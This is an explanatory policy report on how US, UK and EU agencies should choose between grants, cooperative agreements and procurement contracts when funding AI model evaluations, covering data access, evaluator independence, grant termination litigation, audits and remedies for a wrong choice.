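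This rule restricts only the agency. An evaluator generally doesn't have to open its records to the public, and FOIA mostly doesn't cover records that stay under the evaluator's control. A non-profit with 2,000 secret virology questions can therefore usually keep them secret under a grant, but the agency can't count on being able to require this.

The non-profit takes a greater risk if it sends the agency a copy, because FOIA generally covers records that recipients hand over. Sending only the scores and a description of the method would be safer, but the agency has a right to obtain data produced under the award and might exercise that right. An evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality should tell the agency before accepting the grant, so that they can agree which data the evaluator will produce with the agency's money.

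Under section 200.315(e), FOIA can reach research data held by the evaluator only if the findings came from the award, they have been published, and the government used them to develop an action with "the force and effect of law". Findings count as published if they appear in a peer-reviewed journal or if an agency publicly cites them in developing such an action.

Most of CAISI's work would not trigger this rule, because NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary. But if the Commerce Department issued a binding regulation on biological testing and cited the university's $800,000 uplift study, anyone could ask for the data needed to validate the study. If the department requested the data in response, the university would have to supply the novices' scores. It could leave out trade secrets, commercial information and anything that identified a participant.

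That last exclusion matters for recruiting volunteers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research*, opponents of the original rule warned that research participants would believe the government might obtain confidential information about them.

The definition of research data doesn't expressly exclude dangerous information. If the study's records include a chatbot's correct instructions for growing a virus, those instructions are not the university's trade secret, and a scientist might need them to check the findings. The university could argue that they are "similar information which is protected under law", and the agency could look for a FOIA exemption once it had the instructions, but neither is certain to work. An agency that expects to base a regulation on such data should use a contract to set rules for handling them, and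 it is probably making a purchase anyway.

### Grants and an evaluator's independence

A government may hope for a particular result, such as good news about a model its departments already use or bad news before a vote on regulation. People will trust an evaluation more if the evaluator could safely have reported a result the government didn't want.

A grant offers some protection. The evaluator designs the project, owns what it produces and can usually publish without permission. The agency has no right to reject a report because it dislikes the conclusion. The First Amendment helps too. OMB, explaining its proposed grant rules in the Federal Register (2026), accepted that the government can choose which activities to fund but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. An evaluator with a grant to study agent hijacking can therefore criticise the government's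 AI policy at its own expense. (Contractors have some protection against retaliation for their speech as well.)

British guidance now mentions grant recipients' independence. The government agreed a Civil Society Covenant with voluntary organisations in July 2025, and *Grant Agreements* tells departments to avoid "unfairly impinging on each recipient's freedom to manage their activities". Research grants may cover the cost of publishing results. Recipients may give evidence to parliamentary committees on subjects related to the grant. They can also complain to the Cabinet Office about terms that break the covenant's principles without good reason.

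The same guidance lets recipients spend money from other sources as they like, "except where the activity could cause reputational damage to the Government". If an evaluator used a donor's money to show that AISI had missed a dangerous ability, the findings could well embarrass the government. Evaluators should ask the department to exclude honest research findings from any such term.

Most of these protections could also go into a contract. For example, the agency could let the evaluator publish 30 days after delivering its report, with only trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The two sides could also agree on the method before anyone saw a result, and the agency could promise to accept any report that followed it. The evaluator would then receive the full price even if the agency disliked the findings.

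Such terms protect a single report better than they protect the evaluator's chance of further work. NIST has five suppliers for chemical and biological tests, so it could respond to an unwelcome report by giving the next order to another supplier. But grant recipients also need renewals, and political appointees now review US grants. OMB's proposal would also require a programme's goals to be "aligned with administration policies and priorities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). At present, a contract with good publication terms probably protects an American evaluator at least as well as a grant does.

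### How extra controls turn a grant into a purchase

Suppose the agency funding the $500,000 public benchmark worries about its money and keeps adding terms. It first asks for quarterly reports, which are normal for a grant. It then requires its scientists to approve each stage of the work, which points towards a cooperative agreement. Next, it replaces the team's plan with a list of 400 test cases that its own staff need, and withholds $100,000 until it has accepted all of them. Finally, it adds a right to request tests of any three models and receive a private report within two weeks.

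By this point the agency has specified a product, reserved the right to reject it and ordered a service for itself. A rival firm could use the agreement as evidence that the agency is buying something.

Terms that entitle the agency to something it specified for its own use have this effect, which close involvement alone would not have had. A term that helps the agency check whether its money is supporting the agreed project is usually safe in a grant, but one that guarantees the agency a product or service belongs in a procurement contract.

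The UK's model terms show how much control a grant can give the funder. The government strongly recommends its Model Grant Funding Agreement, which has a short version for grants of up to £100,000. Under *Grant Agreements*, a department should agree "indicative" milestones or performance measures with the recipient, and specify when it will suspend payments, recover money or end the grant for poor performance. Where possible, it should release each payment only after receiving satisfactory reports on progress and spending. If its policy changes during the grant, it has to renegotiate the agreement with the recipient.

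A grant on these terms is still not a purchase. Markham and Brennan associate contracts with clear, specific outputs and with service credits, which are price cuts for poor performance. Under the grant, a department could ask a university for its first test cases by June and pause payments if the team had done no work. But if it deducted £5,000 for each week of delay, it would be treating the university as a supplier.

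Markham and Brennan also warn that a recipient generally can't enforce a grant against the funder unless the parties sign it as a deed, a more formal legal document. A British evaluator that plans to rely on a grant to pay new staff should ask for a deed.

### Ending an award early

A US agency can end a contract for its own convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It must then pay for completed work and the reasonable cost of winding down. Courts have said that the supplier should not suffer from the government's decision, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes in its advice to grant recipients. Clause 52.242-15 also lets an agency stop the work for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree.

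Girovasi describes older rules under which an agency needed the recipient's consent to end a grant, unless the recipient had broken the terms or performed badly. A 2020 revision let agencies end a grant, where the law allows, if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

OMB's proposed rule would let an agency end a grant whenever it decides that this is in its own interest, and would add a power to suspend grants. OMB modelled both powers on the FAR's clauses, and a commentary in the National Law Review objected that this treats recipients less like partners and "more like vendors". The proposal exempts the Commerce Department's awards under the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductors, but not NIST's ordinary research grants.

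Congress has temporarily blocked the rule, but some agencies are adopting parts of it themselves. Stone (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Would Have More Power to Cut Off Grants* that the Department of Education, which ended more than $2 billion of grants in 2025, has drafted rules that would give it more freedom to end grants. An evaluator therefore needs to read its funding agency's rules as well as Part 200.

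### The Supreme Court's 2025 orders

In February 2025 the Department of Education began cancelling teacher-training grants. It kept 5 of 109 and sent the other recipients near-identical letters saying their grants no longer fitted its priorities. Eight states sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the department to keep paying.

On 4 April, in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend that order. The states had sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. The majority thought the Act probably didn't let the judge order the government to pay money it owed under a grant. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims. The Court did not decide whether the cancellations were lawful, and Justice Kagan noted in her dissent that the government had not defended their legality.

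The Court applied the same reasoning on 21 August to research grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had cancelled. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), five justices suspended a judge's ruling that had restored the grants. But a different majority of five left in place the judge's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations.

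Justice Barrett was the only member of both majorities. In her view, recipients can challenge a policy in an ordinary district court but have to go to the Court of Federal Claims over their own grants. They may have to bring the cases one after the other, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while another court is considering one based on substantially the same facts.

Both orders applied only while appeals continued, but Justice Gorsuch wrote that lower courts must follow the reasoning of such orders. Judges have since tried to work out which claims they can still hear. Law360's *Ill. Judge Says Claims Court Must Hear DEI Grant Fight* reports that in June 2026 a federal court in Illinois sent a dispute over two education grants to the Court of Federal Claims, but found that the Illinois court could probably still hear the recipients' First Amendment claims.

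Recipients did better in Massachusetts, where a judge ruled on 17 July that the administration could not use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of existing grants and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*. Gillies (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*, wrote that billions of dollars in funding were at stake.

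On 7 August an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on grants from EPA and other agencies but said agencies can't be forced to pay the grants out, as Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*. In October another appeals court heard the government's challenge to a ruling for Harvard, which had sued over a freeze on more than $2 billion. The judges seemed to think Harvard had sued in the right court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*.

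Under these decisions, an evaluator can probably sue over a cancelled grant but can't expect a court to restore the money quickly. Suppose a non-profit has a two-year, $1 million grant that pays five of its eight staff, and the agency cancels it after eight months. The non-profit might win compensation two years later, when the team has left and the models it was studying are obsolete. It would have a better chance of getting a quick court order if it could challenge a general policy or show that the agency was punishing it for its findings. Punishment would be hard to prove from a standard cancellation letter that mentions only the agency's priorities.

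If the agency ends a contract, the supplier usually loses its future work too, but it has a clear claim to its costs so far and to the reasonable cost of stopping. Part 200 also lets a grant recipient charge some costs that it had properly committed to and couldn't cancel, so the difference in money may be small if the agency pays promptly.

An evaluator that depends on a grant can limit the damage by drawing money as soon as the rules allow and finding a second funder for the staff it most needs to keep. It should also keep a copy of the termination terms it signed, since the July ruling suggests that a later policy change can't change them. But in OMB's view an agency can add broader termination terms through a lawful amendment, so the evaluator should read any amendment before accepting it, even one that seems only to extend the deadline.

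## Finding, challenging and repairing a wrong choice

An award's paperwork often shows that officials have labelled a purchase a grant. Anyone who sees the paperwork can quote it against the agency, so officials should check it for this problem before anyone else does.

### Warning signs in an award file

The strongest sign that a grant or cooperative agreement should have been a procurement contract is that officials can name a model and require the evaluator to test it, because the agency is then buying a testing service. Sending the results only to the agency is another sign, though an evaluator may have its own safety reasons for not publishing.

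The payment terms can also suggest that a grant should have been a procurement contract. A profit margin needs explaining, because a grant normally covers only costs. Payment per test is weaker evidence, since US grant rules also allow fixed payments as the recipient completes agreed work. It is stronger evidence when the agency decides how many tests to order.

Sometimes an official has written that a contract would take too long. This suggests that somebody considered a contract first, presumably because there was something to buy, but it doesn't prove that the award is a purchase.

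Officials should read later amendments as carefully as the original award. NASA Office of Inspector General (2011) identified three additions to grants, totaling $410,191, that should have been contracts because the recipient was doing work that NASA employees or contractors would otherwise have done. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake by adding $60,000 to a research grant to pay for an urgent test.

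### A marked-up award notice

Here is an invented notice, with the troublesome phrases in bold.

> The agency will award a grant of $600,000 to Northfield Evaluation, a company, to **support the agency's pre-release testing programme**. Over 12 months, Northfield will **test ten models that the agency selects**. It will **send each report only to the agency, within 14 days**. The agency will pay **$60,000 for each report it accepts, including $4,500 of profit**. It chose a grant **because a contract could not be ready before the next model release**.

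The table gives wording that would suit a real grant.

| Phrase | Problem | Wording for a real grant |
|---|---|---|
| "support the agency's pre-release testing programme" | The programme belongs to the agency | "support Northfield's research into why tests of the same model give different results" |
| "test ten models selected by the agency" | The agency is ordering tests | "Northfield will choose models that suit its research plan" |
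| "send each report only to the agency, within 14 days" | Nobody else can use the results | "Northfield will publish its methods and findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker" |
| "$60,000 for each report it accepts, including $4,500 of profit" | This is a price for a product | "The agency will pay allowable costs of up to $600,000, with no profit" |
| "because a contract could not be ready" | Speed is not one of the FGCAA's criteria | "The principal purpose is to support measurement research, which the agency's statute authorises" |

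The new wording describes a different project, so the agency can use it only if it wants that project. The agency can check by showing the rewritten notice to the official who asked for the tests. If that official objects that Northfield might choose the wrong models or publish too late to be useful, the agency wants to buy ten tests and needs a contract. Changing the notice while still ordering the same tests by email would only give a rival better evidence for a challenge.

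### Who can object in the United States

| Forum | Who can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | A firm that says the agency is avoiding procurement law | Recommend that the agency end the award or hold a competition |
| Court of Federal Claims | An actual or would-be bidder for what it says is a contract | Block or overturn the award; repay the cost of preparing a bid |
| Federal district court | A losing applicant for real assistance | Overturn an unlawful decision under the Administrative Procedure Act |
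| Inspector general | Anyone with information | Investigate, question costs and recommend changes |

GAO doesn't review ordinary complaints about who won a grant. It explained in *Resource Development Program & Services, Inc* (1989) that the challenger must first make some showing that the agency should have used a procurement contract.

The challenger also has to be quick. In GAO's *Tactical Solutions International, Inc* (2020), a company had applied for a State Department cooperative agreement to improve security and access to justice in Syria. Applications closed on 24 January 2020, and the department rejected the company's application in April. The company protested in May, arguing that the department was really buying services. GAO dismissed the protest because the notice had clearly offered cooperative agreements, so the company should have objected before the January deadline.

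If a "grant" competition looks like a purchase, a commercial evaluator therefore has to protest while it still hopes to win. An agency that skips the competition can't rely on this deadline, because there are no applications, but a firm should still protest within days of learning about the award.

The Court of Federal Claims can order an agency to act. According to GAO, courts can grant any appropriate relief in a bid protest, but can award money only for the costs of preparing a bid and proposal, so a firm that lost the chance of a $600,000 contract can't recover the profit it expected.

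Which of the two kinds of court should hear a challenge depends on the point in dispute. A claim that the award is a purchase belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court will dismiss the case if it decides, as the appeals court did in *Hymas*, that the award is real assistance. The law firm Feldesman's *Important Decision Issued On Challenges to Financial Assistance Awards* (2016) noted that losing applicants could still go to a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. There they would have to argue that the agency ran its grant competition unlawfully, rather than that it needed a contract.

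### TMC and the Commerce Department

A challenge can also come from a firm that never dealt directly with the agency. In the 1990s, a bureau of the Commerce Department had a cooperative agreement with a non-profit. The non-profit held a competition for a subcontract, and a company called TMC lost.

TMC sued the department, claiming that the bureau had used the cooperative agreement as a ruse to avoid procurement law. The court accepted that it could hear the challenge. While responding to one part of the suit, the department concluded that the subcontract mainly served a need of the bureau's own programme, so the bureau should have bought the work directly under a procurement contract.

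Sharp told this story in January 1998 to warn the department's officials, and concluded that subcontractors who lose a bid could sue over a misused grant or cooperative agreement. His account ends with the department's admission, so it is better evidence of what a lawsuit can reveal than of what a court would order.

A company in TMC's position would have a harder time today. In *Acclaim Systems, Inc* (2023), a small business protested to GAO after losing a competition to build a technology platform for food and agriculture regulators. A non-profit had run the competition with money from a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cooperative agreement. GAO dismissed the protest because the non-profit was not a federal agency and nothing in the record showed that the FDA had done more than provide the money.

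Challenging a choice in court has also become harder. District courts lost their power to hear bid protests on 1 January 2001. In August 2025, the Federal Circuit's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* limited protests in the Court of Federal Claims to actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest in the contract. Percipient, which sold AI software for interpreting images, had not bid for a large intelligence contract because it could do only part of the work. It later complained that the agency had not properly considered its product, but the court held that it could not sue. In January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026).

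TMC could still argue that it would have bid for the contract the bureau should have offered. A small evaluator that tests only cyber abilities would find it harder to challenge a single award that also covers biology and persuasion, because it could not have bid for all of the work.

Suppose a foundation with a CAISI cooperative agreement holds a competition among evaluators to test eight models, and CAISI supplied the list of models. That list would be a losing evaluator's best evidence, because it suggests that CAISI was ordering the tests through the foundation. If the foundation had chosen the models for its own research, the case would look much more like Acclaim's.

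### What inspectors general have found

Inspectors general can examine awards that no rival has challenged. The Department of the Interior's Office of Inspector General examined 119 cooperative agreements from fiscal years 2001 to 2003, worth about $73 million, and concluded that 74 should have been procurement contracts (*Proper Use of Cooperative Agreements Could Improve Interior’s Initiatives for Collaborative Partnerships*, 2007). The department had awarded 100 of the 119 without inviting competition.

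The auditors chose the files by judgement because the department's data were unreliable. The 62% failure rate they found is therefore not an estimate for the whole department, but the individual cases are hard to defend. The US Geological Survey had used an agreement originally meant for joint research with a university to pay 28 full-time contractors who worked only for the Survey. The Fish and Wildlife Service had signed a $25,000 agreement for maintenance on its refuges and then amended it 20 times, raising its value to about $4.15 million.

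Legal review did not reliably catch wrong choices. Lawyers had reviewed 38 of the 74 agreements that the auditors thought should have been contracts. In March 2006 the department began requiring a legal review above $750,000, but 105 of the 119 agreements were too small to require one, as is the $600,000 award to Northfield.

Some Interior officials believed that an agency with the power to sign both contracts and cooperative agreements could choose either. The auditors said it could do so only if a statute expressly exempted the work from the FGCAA. NIST's officials could make the same mistake, because their statute lists contracts, grants and cooperative agreements together.

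The NASA Office of Inspector General found a similar problem in *NASA's Management of Universities Space Research Association's Cooperative Agreements* (2021). It examined 21 of the non-profit association's agreements, worth about $476 million, and concluded that 12 should have been contracts. Because every agreement was with the same recipient, the result can't be applied to all of NASA's awards.

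Eleven of the 12 paid the organisation to recruit and place interns at NASA. The case against these was strong because two NASA centres were already buying similar services through contracts, and NASA's finance officials agreed that the agency had made a mistake.

The twelfth, for Earth science research, was more debatable. The agreement referred to task orders and a fee on top of costs, and it required annual performance assessments, all of which are typical of contracts. NASA staff had also added administrative work for a visiting scientists' programme. But the auditors also argued that research supporting NASA's science objectives directly benefits NASA. By that argument alone, most research that an agency funds for its mission would count as a purchase. NASA kept the cooperative agreement, citing its purpose and its flexibility, though only purpose counts under the FGCAA.

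An audit may come too late to help a rival evaluator. The NASA audit took 15 months, from March 2020 to June 2021, and Interior's auditors reported more than three years after the period they examined. After delays that long, a developer would probably have replaced the AI models an agency had paid to test.

As of early December 2026, no public bid protest, lawsuit or audit finding appears to have concerned the choice of instrument for an AI evaluation award. *Percipient.ai* involved AI software, but not an award for evaluating models.

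Congress has come closest to challenging an agency's choice of instrument. On 14 December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they were worried the institute might fund outside organisations whose research would not be transparent. The leaders of two subcommittees, from both parties, also signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). The signatories were mainly concerned with the quality and openness of the research. The lack of cases is probably partly because these awards are so new, so it is weak evidence that agencies have classified them all correctly.

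### Remedies and risks in the UK and the EU

A British supplier that thinks a department has disguised a contract as a grant can sue under Part 9 of the Procurement Act 2023. According to the UK government's guidance, the supplier must show that it has suffered, or risks suffering, a loss because the department broke the Act, for instance by awarding a contract directly without proper justification.

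A court can overturn the decision before the department signs, but afterwards the usual remedy is damages. The court can also set the contract aside if the challenging supplier had no proper chance to object earlier, for example because the department never published a required award notice. This is a real risk with a mislabelled grant, because officials who think they are making a grant have no reason to publish a contract notice. The supplier must normally sue within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the breach. A claim to set the contract aside must also start within six months of signature.

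EU member states must offer comparable remedies under the Remedies Directive (89/665/EEC). If a ministry awards a contract without publishing a notice that the law requires, a national court or review body can declare the contract ineffective. The court or body can keep the contract in force for overriding reasons of general interest, but must then fine the ministry or shorten the contract. Member states can require such claims to be filed within six months of signature. The directive doesn't cover the European Commission's own awards, so a firm objecting to an AI Office grant would normally have to go to the EU's General Court within two months.

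Trowers & Hamlins names VAT and subsidy control as two major risks of getting the classification wrong. The evaluator may have to bear the VAT, as with the unexpected £83,333 bill on a £500,000 "grant". A subsidy problem can cost the evaluator more. In Britain, a competitor can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review a subsidy, and the tribunal can order the public body to recover it. In the EU, the Commission can make a member state recover unlawful aid with interest.

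If EU funds paid for part of an evaluation and auditors find that the ministry should have held a competition but did not, the ministry may also have to give up some or all of that money. It would then have to cover the lost amount from its own budget.

### Repairing the award

An agency that finds that it has used a grant to make a purchase should stop ordering tests under the grant and record what went wrong. It should leave the original papers unchanged, because altering them would look like concealment. Its next step depends on how much of the award is really a purchase.

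Splitting the work is the best repair when most of the project is real research. The agency removes the tests from the grant and buys them separately, as in the two-award example for CAISI. The agency should also check what the evaluator has already charged to the grant, since some of that money may have paid for tests.

If nearly everything is a purchase, as with Northfield, the agency should convert the award to a contract. Retitling the old agreement isn't enough, because the lack of competition was part of the problem. The agency needs to hold a competition, place an order under a suitable existing contract, or justify a direct award on a ground the law allows.

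NASA planned to replace its internship agreements with contracts but extended the agreements until August 2022 while it prepared. This kept the internship programme running, but NASA spent another year using agreements that its own auditors considered wrong. An AI agency with suppliers already in place should need a much shorter transition.

If an exemption applies, a government body may be able to correct a wrongly chosen grant without holding a competition. Suppose a British department gives a university a £300,000 "grant" for a new testing method and then realises that it has bought a research service. If the work is meant to benefit the public, the research exemption may cover it. The department could then replace the grant with a contract, though it would still have to deal with VAT.

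Officials should be more careful about using an exemption just because a purchase has run into trouble. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a US Defense Department "other transaction" with a cloud computing company. GAO recommended that the department end the agreement, Federal News Network reported. The department could then hold a competition, justify a contract without one, or check whether it could meet the conditions for an other transaction. In a February 2025 case brought by Raytheon and summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, the Court of Federal Claims also confirmed that it can hear some protests over other transactions.

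Ending the award and starting again is the last resort, because the agency may have to pay winding-up costs and could lose the team. Making a new award also takes time. NIST opened a competition for a semiconductor research institute in May 2024 and made the award about eight months later, in January 2025 (Lofgren and Stevens, 2025). Lofgren and Stevens considered the process fair, though some people had complained to Congress that it was too slow. An evaluation award would be much smaller and should take less time, but even a process of about four months could end after the model is released.

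A wrong choice is much easier to correct before signing. When NASA's auditors objected to the plan for another Earth science cooperative agreement, officials replied that it was probably too late to change because they were already evaluating proposals. But NASA had reserved the right to cancel the competition and, as of April 2021, had not chosen a winner.
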